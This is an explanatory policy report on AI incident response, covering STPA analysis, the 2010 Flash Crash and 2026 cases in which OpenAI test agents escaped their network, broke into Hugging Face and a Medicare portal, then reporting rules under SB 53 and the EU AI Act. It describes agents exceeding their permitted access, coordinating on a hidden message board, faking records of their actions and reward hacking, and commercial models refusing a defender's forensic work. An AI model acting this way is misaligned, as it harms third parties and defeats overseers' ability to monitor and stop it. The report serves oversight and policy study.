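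Carlucci and colleagues carried out this kind of analysis for a developer's internal coding agent. Their control structure has an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, which acts on the company's code. One unsafe action they identified is that the oversight team orders the agent killed only after it has produced harmful output. They traced this to two possible causes. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or a warning already in the system may arrive late, sit in a queue or get lost on its way to the team.

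Nothing in the system is broken, but the company still cannot stop the agent in time. An event tree might miss this by reducing everything to one branch, "Does the kill command work?", because an engineer who tested the command would correctly answer yes. Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act much faster than the people who control them.

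The same approach can reveal that nobody holds a particular power. When Carlucci and colleagues examined developers' published safety frameworks and related regulation, they found a named role with authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but none with authority to reduce it. They also found nobody named as responsible for pausing a system or reporting an incident. Companies may have appointed such people without saying so, but an outside authority would not know whom to call.

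In an incident with several actors, the organisation that can stop the agent is often not the one that can see the harm. The developer can stop the agent, but only the logistics firm sees the damage. A cloud provider could suspend the server that the agent uses, but it knows only that its customer pays on time. A better kill command would help them little, because they lack a way to alert each other, such as a security contact who answers at night and can act on a stranger's report.

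STPA gives no probabilities, and different analysts can draw different control structures from the same evidence. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found because that would have required data that developers do not publish. Barrett and colleagues studied a simple system with one human controller and left systems with several AI agents or no single controller to future work. An AI incident that involves several companies and governments has both features, so it is not yet clear how well STPA handles the cases where missing feedback may matter most.

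### The Flash Crash of 2010

Financial markets have already had a cascade involving automated systems that belonged to different firms. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and securities. Investors had started the day worried about a European government default. E-mini futures are contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By the early afternoon, standing orders to buy them had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW.

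FOW relates the regulators' findings minute by minute, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote them at length. In US Eastern time, the sequence was:

- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
- 2:41 to 2:44: High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought about 3,300 contracts and now sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell by about 3%. Trading volume rose, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.
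- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: The high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing orders to buy dropped to $58 million.
- 2:45:28: An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed.
- 2:40 to 3:00: A second crisis spread through individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40, some of them at a penny or at $100,000.
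- 3:08: E-mini prices were almost back to where they had been before the drop.

The fund's program ran as its owner had instructed, but it was flawed because it used trading volume to judge how fast it could sell. As high-frequency traders passed the contracts among themselves, volume rose while the number of real buyers fell. The program had no instruction to check the price, which would have shown the problem. It kept selling until 2:51, several minutes after the market had started to recover.

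The high-frequency traders did not behave unusually either. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction during trading hours that day and the three days before. They found that the relationship between price changes and trading by 16 high-frequency accounts stayed the same during the crash. Together the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The danger came from a large order, a shortage of buyers and several programs that responded to one another, so a test of any one program on a normal day could have missed it.

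The agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regulators based their description of the futures market partly on an early version of the Kirilenko study, and all four of its authors had worked for the futures regulator as employees or contractors. The market data company Nanex disputed the mutual fund's role, arguing that the fund never placed orders designed to execute immediately. Other researchers found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which are designed to execute immediately. The timings and the price falls are much better established than each participant's share of the blame.

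The crisis in individual shares shows how precautions can add to the harm. As prices fell, many firms' trading systems shut down automatically. FOW reports that staff then had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms withdrew, others offered much worse prices, and those that switched to manual trading could handle only a few shares. Withdrawing was reasonable for each firm, and the market could have done without any one of them, but so many left at the same time that some shares had no serious buyers.

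AI agents could produce a similar cascade outside finance. Suppose the logistics firm disconnects its server and its customers' purchasing agents all run on one model. Within minutes, the agents all move their shipments to the same rival, whose booking system fails under the load. Agents working for the rival's own customers then start looking for other carriers. The intruder entered only one company's systems, and every later failure comes from software acting to protect its owner. If the agents had used different models or waited for different lengths of time before switching, the rival's system might have handled the load.

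Financial markets also have safeguards that the logistics industry lacks. The futures exchange could pause all trading in the E-mini because every trade took place on its platform. After the market closed, the stock exchanges and the securities industry's own regulator cancelled share trades made at prices more than 60% away from earlier prices. In logistics, nobody can pause every purchasing agent at once, and no authority can undo the theft of a password.

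### What nobody can estimate yet

Several of the quantities in these models have no reliable values for AI.

The AI Incident Database is the most comprehensive public record of AI incidents, but its number of entries cannot show how often escapes or other types of incident occur. Hoffmann points out that the database depends on journalism and therefore overrepresents cases that attract attention. A journalist may never hear about a test that broke out of its network and harmed nobody.

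The conditional probabilities are no better known. Carlucci and colleagues explain that there is no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps. There has been no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate, and tests of models' tendency to misbehave are still too immature to fill the gap. Estimates are more feasible for cyberattacks in which people misuse AI, because security specialists have a standard list of attack stages and decades of evidence about them. The early steps of the pathway resemble such an attack and may become measurable first. The last step depends on how the public and governments react to a kind of event they have not seen before.

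The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of components that failed together from a common cause at American nuclear plants, and they use it to estimate how likely such failures are to happen again. A comparable estimate for AI would need a record of safeguards that failed together at different companies, and of the models and services those companies shared.

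The doubling time is unknown too, and one measurement might not be enough to establish it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says methods of this kind are hard to apply to AI systems, partly because the systems can adapt to new contexts and are difficult to interpret. A valve has roughly the same chance of sticking in each test, but an agent that meets a closed port may try something else, so its rate of spread in one network is weak evidence of its rate in the next.

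These uncertainties multiply along with the probabilities. If each of the four values in the invented example could be three times too high or three times too low, the chance that an escape becomes a crisis could be anywhere from 1 in 22,500 to 29%, a range too wide for any government to set a budget on. The tree can still help compare precautions, because halving any one of the four probabilities halves their product, whatever the other three are. A planner who cannot estimate the total risk can still ask which probability would be cheapest to halve. The comparison stops being useful if a common fault accounts for most of the risk, and the tree alone cannot show whether it does.

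## Two agent incidents of 2026, decision by decision

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody noticed until August. Both cases resemble the invented break-in at the logistics firm. The companies and officials involved have published enough to show when they made most of their decisions.

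The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents escaped from the test network, found login credentials that other people had exposed on the internet, and used them to get into Hugging Face's internal systems. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, but an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

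The fullest account of the developer's side is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Hugging Face had published its own timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The two accounts agree on the main dates but differ on some times. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that Hugging Face dates the agents' first administrator-level command on an outside machine to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table gives 11:34 for what appears to be the same step.

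### The July incident, day by day

| Date (UTC) | Who knew what | What they could have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Close the route and warn the leaders in charge of incident response. | Those leaders still did not know about the board in early July. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the board and probing the network. | Stop the run. | On-call staff advised that stopping it was not required. |
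| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. | Keep the hacking tests off until someone could explain how the agents were cooperating. | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and told its maker. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again. Neither company knew. | OpenAI could have set an automatic halt for any outside connection. | The tests continued. |
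| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its production systems but did not know who it was. | Cut access at the first sign, or keep watching to learn more. | It cut access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had done it, but not which model they used or who ran them. | Wait until it had a culprit. | It published an account, reported the case to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. |
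| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the disclosure. Its responders also knew that agents had taken over an internal service two weeks before. | Search its test logs for contact with Hugging Face. | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym. They saw no link to Hugging Face. | Stop all the runs at the first alert. | They began stopping the runs at 17:37. |
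| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. | Investigate alone until certain. | It contacted Hugging Face the same day, blocked the test and restricted its research systems' outside connections. |
| 21 July | Both companies knew the source. | Finish the investigation before going public. | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. |
| 25 July | OpenAI knew which model had done most of it. | Go on using the model under tighter controls. | It stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. |

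### The warnings before the attack

In May, agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the internal service from which they downloaded software. The first request came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

The decision of 27 June is the most instructive because detection worked. An automatic tool raised the alarm, and the responders connected it to the right test and understood that the agents were using the software service to communicate and to move through the network. They had the means to stop the run but did not. Some hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability, which may have made the activity look less alarming than it was. In system-theoretic process analysis, this is a case of a controller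 failing to give a necessary command.

Eight days later the responders acted, but they treated the incident as a break-in through a faulty product. They repaired the fault, reported it to the manufacturer and had the service running again at 01:16 on 6 July. The repair closed only one route. Agents of the same kind, with the same kind of task, looked for another and were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI admits that its existence and significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detection and response.

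The delay may also have changed the model. OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, when the message board was already active, according to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), reconstructed from a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's report confirms that the agents that found a new way to communicate on 8 July had been in training while the board and the internet route were open. The timing does not prove that they learned the behaviour there, but closing the board in May would have removed that possibility.

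OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its planned changes include setting rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and clarifying who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Carlucci and colleagues had found that developers' published documents named no role with the power to pause a system. Somebody at OpenAI could evidently stop a test, but the planned changes suggest it was unclear who had to decide.

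### How two investigations became one

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. On Thursday 16 July the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which puts detection on 12 or 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which language models sort security alerts. It also lists improvements, including alerting that calls a responder within minutes "any day of the week", so weekend alerts were probably slower before. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

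To reconstruct the intrusion, Hugging Face then needed to feed thousands of real attack commands to a language model. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

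By 16 July Hugging Face could describe the intruder's behaviour in detail but could not say who was responsible. It considered that the unknown model could be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had broken, or an openly available one that somebody was using without restrictions. Both explanations assume that a person intended the attack. Users could still act on what Hugging Face published, because replacing an access token helps no matter who stole it.

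OpenAI's query the next day was a missed chance. Its staff asked what the incident might have done to OpenAI, and apparently not whether OpenAI might have caused it. (In the Black Hat talk OpenAI dated this contact to 16 July, and the later technical report to 17 July.)

On 19 July a second, unconnected investigation began inside OpenAI. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first order to stop the test runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to halt the runs, one agent solved its hacking task in the intended way.

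OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through routine cleanup. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and that its investigators had found the internet name of OpenAI's software service and the same outside storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and comparing it took less than a day once they discussed it.

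Hugging Face believed that the agents had attacked it to steal the test's solutions, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded otherwise. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had worked out how to generate valid answers within hours of setting up the board. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Neither motive involves a wish to harm Hugging Face, but the second includes a plan to avoid being caught cheating.

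### Reviews, halts and political reaction

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, although OpenAI had intended each of them to work in isolation. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent acted as an organiser and sent about a tenth of all task assignments on the board while it was active.

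By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the workloads that it knew used the research model's family, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the model. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version that was still running with little traffic. Even the developer needed nine days to stop the model completely after recognising the incident.

The response in the United States was quick. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) records that by early August a House subcommittee on cybersecurity had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Campaign groups had asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. Schneier, who writes on computer security, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law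 against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its author's control. He also suggested that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Hugging Face's losses would have been the same in that case, and the difference would have come entirely from how governments interpreted the event.

These inquiries, the outside review and the halt are consequences of the July incident, since the people involved were acting on it. Several other events only stand near it in the calendar:

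- *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* discusses a bill whose draft carries the date 13 July. Hugging Face did not disclose the intrusion until three days later, so the disclosure cannot have prompted the draft.
- On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The July incident may have prompted the search through 141,006 test runs that found these cases, but the earliest dated from April.
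- On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests. In the most serious, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. These were separate tests, and the July incident did not cause what happened in them.

The link to Australia is better established. OpenAI found the Medicare case during a review it began because of the Hugging Face incident in July (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). That incident therefore caused the discovery and, through it, the political dispute in Australia, but not the access, which had happened on 18 June.

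### The Medicare portal

On 18 June UTC, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregate figures. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the refusal. It reached internal program files and non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

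Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the next three months using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September.

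The message described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff first read it during a routine check almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began to test the claim on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and rated the impact "low". They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security and intelligence agency, at 5:30 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

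The news then moved up the government slowly. The minister's senior advisers heard on 17 September, partly because the agency's security chief had a regular meeting with them. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The security chief replied that nobody had, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem.

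Publicity was a separate decision point. On 18 September, after reports that OpenAI was about to disclose cases in other countries, the minister's staff worried that the company would announce this one first. The security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, while his deputy called the impact "relatively minor".

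OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he told the committee the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his second explanation, that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and looked for technical people to contact. OpenAI now notifies before it fully understands a case, and it told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

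By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Neither the committee nor the taskforce appears to have published findings by late November. The government was by then considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and planning AI safety legislation for 2027. The Medicare case strengthened the argument for a law, but Australia was already interested in regulating AI, as Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI oversight earlier in the year.

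### Where the time went

| Interval | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems until Hugging Face cuts access | About 2 days | Detection |
| Agents regain internet access until OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 11 days | Detection |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June until it stops the ExploitGym runs for good | 22 days | A decision not to stop after detection |
| Hugging Face cuts access until the companies identify the source | 7 days | Attribution |
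| OpenAI finds the link until it tells Hugging Face | Same day | No significant delay |
| Medicare access until OpenAI records it | Almost 8 weeks | Detection |
| OpenAI records the Medicare case until it writes to Services Australia | At least 29 days | A choice not to notify yet |
| OpenAI's email until Services Australia reads it | Almost 36 hours | An unsuitable channel |
| Services Australia reads the email until it confirms the flaw | 4 days | Verification, with a weekend in between |
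| OpenAI's email until the AI Safety Institute hears | 9 days | Slow escalation inside the government |

Attribution took a week in July, in large part because OpenAI had not detected that its test agents were contacting Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have identified OpenAI's unreleased model from its behaviour, because it had never seen the model. OpenAI could have identified it from its own logs, but nobody there knew to look. Once an alert prompted people to check the logs, they needed about a day. Detecting this contact automatically would have shortened attribution more than better forensic methods for victims would have.

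In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the access in its own records and knew at once whose agent was responsible, and the 29-day delay that followed was a choice. Caution about the facts is a weak justification for the whole delay, since OpenAI had told Hugging Face about a possible link on the day it found evidence of one, when it understood much less. It may matter more that in July the victim had already gone public and was following a trail towards OpenAI, so silence would have gained the company very little, whereas in August nobody outside the company knew. This contrast fits Gomez and colleagues' argument that developers have little incentive to report, although it cannot show what OpenAI's staff were thinking.

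The notice could have been sent sooner without being any less accurate. Services Australia could take an old portal offline without knowing why the agent had acted as it did, and it did so within hours of confirming the flaw. During the weeks before the notice, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

Waiting for confirmation also had some value, because a developer that reports every odd log entry would send agencies more warnings than they can check. Services Australia took four days to check one. But the developer could have marked its first message as provisional and sent it to the agency and the national cyber-security authority at the same time. Kwon accepted at the hearing that notice has to reach several parts of a government.

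### The July case on the warning scale

On 6 August, IST applied its indicators to the July incident. It found unauthorised resource acquisition, because the agents had no legitimate reason to be on the internet, let alone in Hugging Face's systems. It also found goal misgeneralisation, citing OpenAI's description of a model "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. IST placed the case, together with the incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute, at Level 2 of its warning scale.

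The first finding is well supported. The second is more debatable, because the model's goal may have differed from the intended one before the test began. OpenAI later reported that cheating had been rewarded during training. In one case, an agent obtained a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. A model that learns to cheat because cheating is rewarded is usually said to be reward hacking.

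METR's report, published three weeks after IST wrote, adds evidence for deception and perhaps scheming. Agents did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. They found a way to make it appear that they had run a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful small-scale fakery. A strict assessor might not count this as deception because the target was a scoring program rather than a person, but human investigators rely on the same records.

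The other indicators fit poorly. Agents created lasting administrator accounts, which gave them continued access to a tool but did not amount to resisting shutdown. The indicator for manipulating users does not apply because the test had no users. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident, but IST's indicator for drift concerns repeated deployment rather than training.

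IST also had to decide whether a test can count as deployment, the question left open when the invented break-in was graded. It judged by where the effects occurred. Because the agents had acted on real production systems, it treated the incidents as having moved beyond testing. That rule is sensible for anyone who has to warn possible victims, but a developer that wants to know whether its released products are safe would need a different one.

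Level 2 looks low on the published criteria. Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and IST had named two. The later evidence of coordination among hundreds of agents meets another Level 3 condition. Concealment and measurable harm, which belong to Level 4, were arguably present as well. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a course description from a security training organisation. Level 4 also requires evidence that such incidents are widespread, which is missing. IST chose Level 2 because several incidents pointed to the same indicator, so the same facts support different levels depending on whether the assessor starts from one case or from the pattern across cases.

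### What outsiders cannot check

The July record is stronger because two companies with different interests kept separate logs. Hugging Face's evidence confirms what the agents did in its systems and when. The public depends on OpenAI's account for everything that happened inside OpenAI, including the decisions of May, June and early July.

The outside review covered little of that. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting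 future reviews, and that this affected its drafting and redactions. The three researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Some basic facts are still missing. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly those instructions ruled out what happened. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This figure comes from OpenAI's own test, and METR's mandate did not include checking the company's claims, so it offers only limited reassurance about OpenAI's public products. METR says in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident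 METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full inquiry would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned remedies address the cause, which could take weeks or months.

Two cases from one developer also cannot show how common such incidents are. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but the public knows only a few of them in any detail. Its review reaches back to November 2025 and was still under way in October, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Most developers have published nothing comparable, which could mean that their agents are safer, that they have been luckier or that they have searched less.

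## Triggers for reporting an incident and seeking international help

OpenAI itself decided when to tell Australia about the Medicare access. A reporting trigger leaves a developer less room for such decisions, because it fixes beforehand which events to report, to whom and how soon. In the invented case, three kinds of event could serve as triggers:

- A capability found before deployment: during testing, the developer learns that its agent can break into well-defended servers. Nothing has gone wrong yet.
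- A dangerous event without confirmed harm: the agent leaves its test network and enters the logistics firm's server, but nobody knows of any damage.
- Harm that has occurred: the logistics firm's systems fail, a hospital does not receive its medicines, and a patient dies.

A trigger based on capability leaves the most time to act, but many of its warnings will be about models that never hurt anyone. Few people would dispute that a death should be reported, but that report comes too late for the victim, and the developer may not know about the death. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer that notices the theft of a model's weights is unlikely to see what happens afterwards. If a rule requires confirmed harm, the chance to intervene may have passed before anyone can confirm it.

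### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

An if-then commitment pairs a capability with a precaution. A developer might promise that if a model can break into a defended network without human help, the company will keep it off the internet until outside testers have checked its safeguards. The commitment needs a testable capability, a test result that triggers the precaution, and a person with the authority to carry it out. Developers publish such commitments in their safety frameworks.

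The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) turned part of this practice into law. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the precautions they trigger, and how the company reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally.

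The law lets developers set their own thresholds and change them. A company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval. If a new model crosses a threshold, the company could raise the threshold instead of holding the model back. A company that breaks its own framework could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to publish a framework.

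Companies need some freedom to rewrite their frameworks, because a threshold can turn out to be too vague or a better test can become available. California law requires a review at least once a year. Publishing the reason for a change puts pressure on the company, since employees, customers and regulators can compare the old and new versions. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company follows its framework. But a commitment that the company can change at any time is least reliable when keeping it would be expensive.

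A tripwire set at release also misses earlier incidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in a test, and an unreleased model did most of it. A hacking test has to give the model tools and a target before anyone knows how capable it is, so the developer needs its strictest containment during the test.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. In the July case, 46 days passed between an OpenAI team's discovery of the agents' message board and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems. That is about half of three months, so the entire build-up could easily have happened between two quarterly summaries.

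Tests can also miss a capability. RAND noted in 2025 that early detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Anyone can modify openly available models after the developer has finished testing them. Capability thresholds therefore need to be combined with triggers based on what a system actually does.

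### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States, passed a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill.

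The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Companies that sign a voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules with California's and with incident reporting in other industries.

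| Rule | Event | Must harm have occurred? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | The AI Office, from companies that signed the code |
| EU AI Act and its code | Breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights | A breach is enough | The AI Office, from companies that signed the code |
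| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk that comes true | Yes | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services |

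The rules also differ on how strong the link between the AI system and the harm must be. SB 53 excludes harm to which the model did not "materially contribute". The EU's definition includes indirect causes, and its code lets a developer report when a link is reasonably likely or, if somebody has died, merely suspected. A developer can therefore report a death under the EU code while it is still investigating. In California, it must decide that the event qualifies before filing a report, though it can amend the report later.

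Most of the rules in the table depend on harm, and neither law requires developers to report near misses in their own right. Gomez and colleagues found some near-miss duties in the European code, but only as part of other tasks, such as updating a risk assessment.

These rules leave out a lot, as the July break-in shows. Nobody is known to have died or suffered physical injury, so the rules on stolen weights and loss of control would not apply. The rule on deception is the most likely to apply, because METR found that the agents had sometimes faked records of their own actions. California's law excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about that, and the developer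 decides before anyone else sees the evidence.

A report to California might not have reached the people who needed it either. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model has entered, or that organisation's government. State officials may pass reports to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first official anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027.

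### The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion

Gomez and colleagues say SB 53 sets high numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. They warn that one death or a few serious injuries would fall far below these thresholds. This account only partly matches the statute.

The figures belong to the definition of "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The California Legislature defines a critical safety incident separately, and one death or bodily injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. This makes Gomez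 and colleagues' warning about one death too broad, and they acknowledge the lower threshold elsewhere in the same paper.

The figures matter more for the other two kinds of incident. On the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk has come true only when harm on that scale has occurred, although the wording leaves some room to argue that less is enough. For deception, the figures refer to the scale of possible harm, so nobody has to be hurt. A developer might have to report a model that secretly disabled its monitoring and could have caused mass casualties, even if staff stopped it within minutes.

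The definitions also differ on property damage. Gomez and colleagues write that the theft of weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage. This matches the definition in California's Labor Code, where it helps determine which employees the law protects as whistleblowers. The developer's duty to report is in the Business and Professions Code, whose definition leaves out property damage. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts and nobody was physically hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under that provision unless the losses were catastrophic.

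Enforcement has a gap too. SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but it sets a penalty for failing to report only for those with revenue above $500 million. A small company that trained a very powerful model would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report.

### Eight criteria for seeking international help

A report to one authority does not settle whether other countries should become involved. Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible considerations and kept eight. They chose those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent in an existing or emerging system, and were practical when information was limited. An assessor works through them in order:

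1. Did AI help to cause the incident? The assessor answers yes or no and records high, medium or low confidence. A confident "no" ends the assessment. If confidence is low, the case stays open while people gather evidence.
2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws exclude military or national security systems. The framework proposes no exclusions, so that severe incidents in these fields remain visible.
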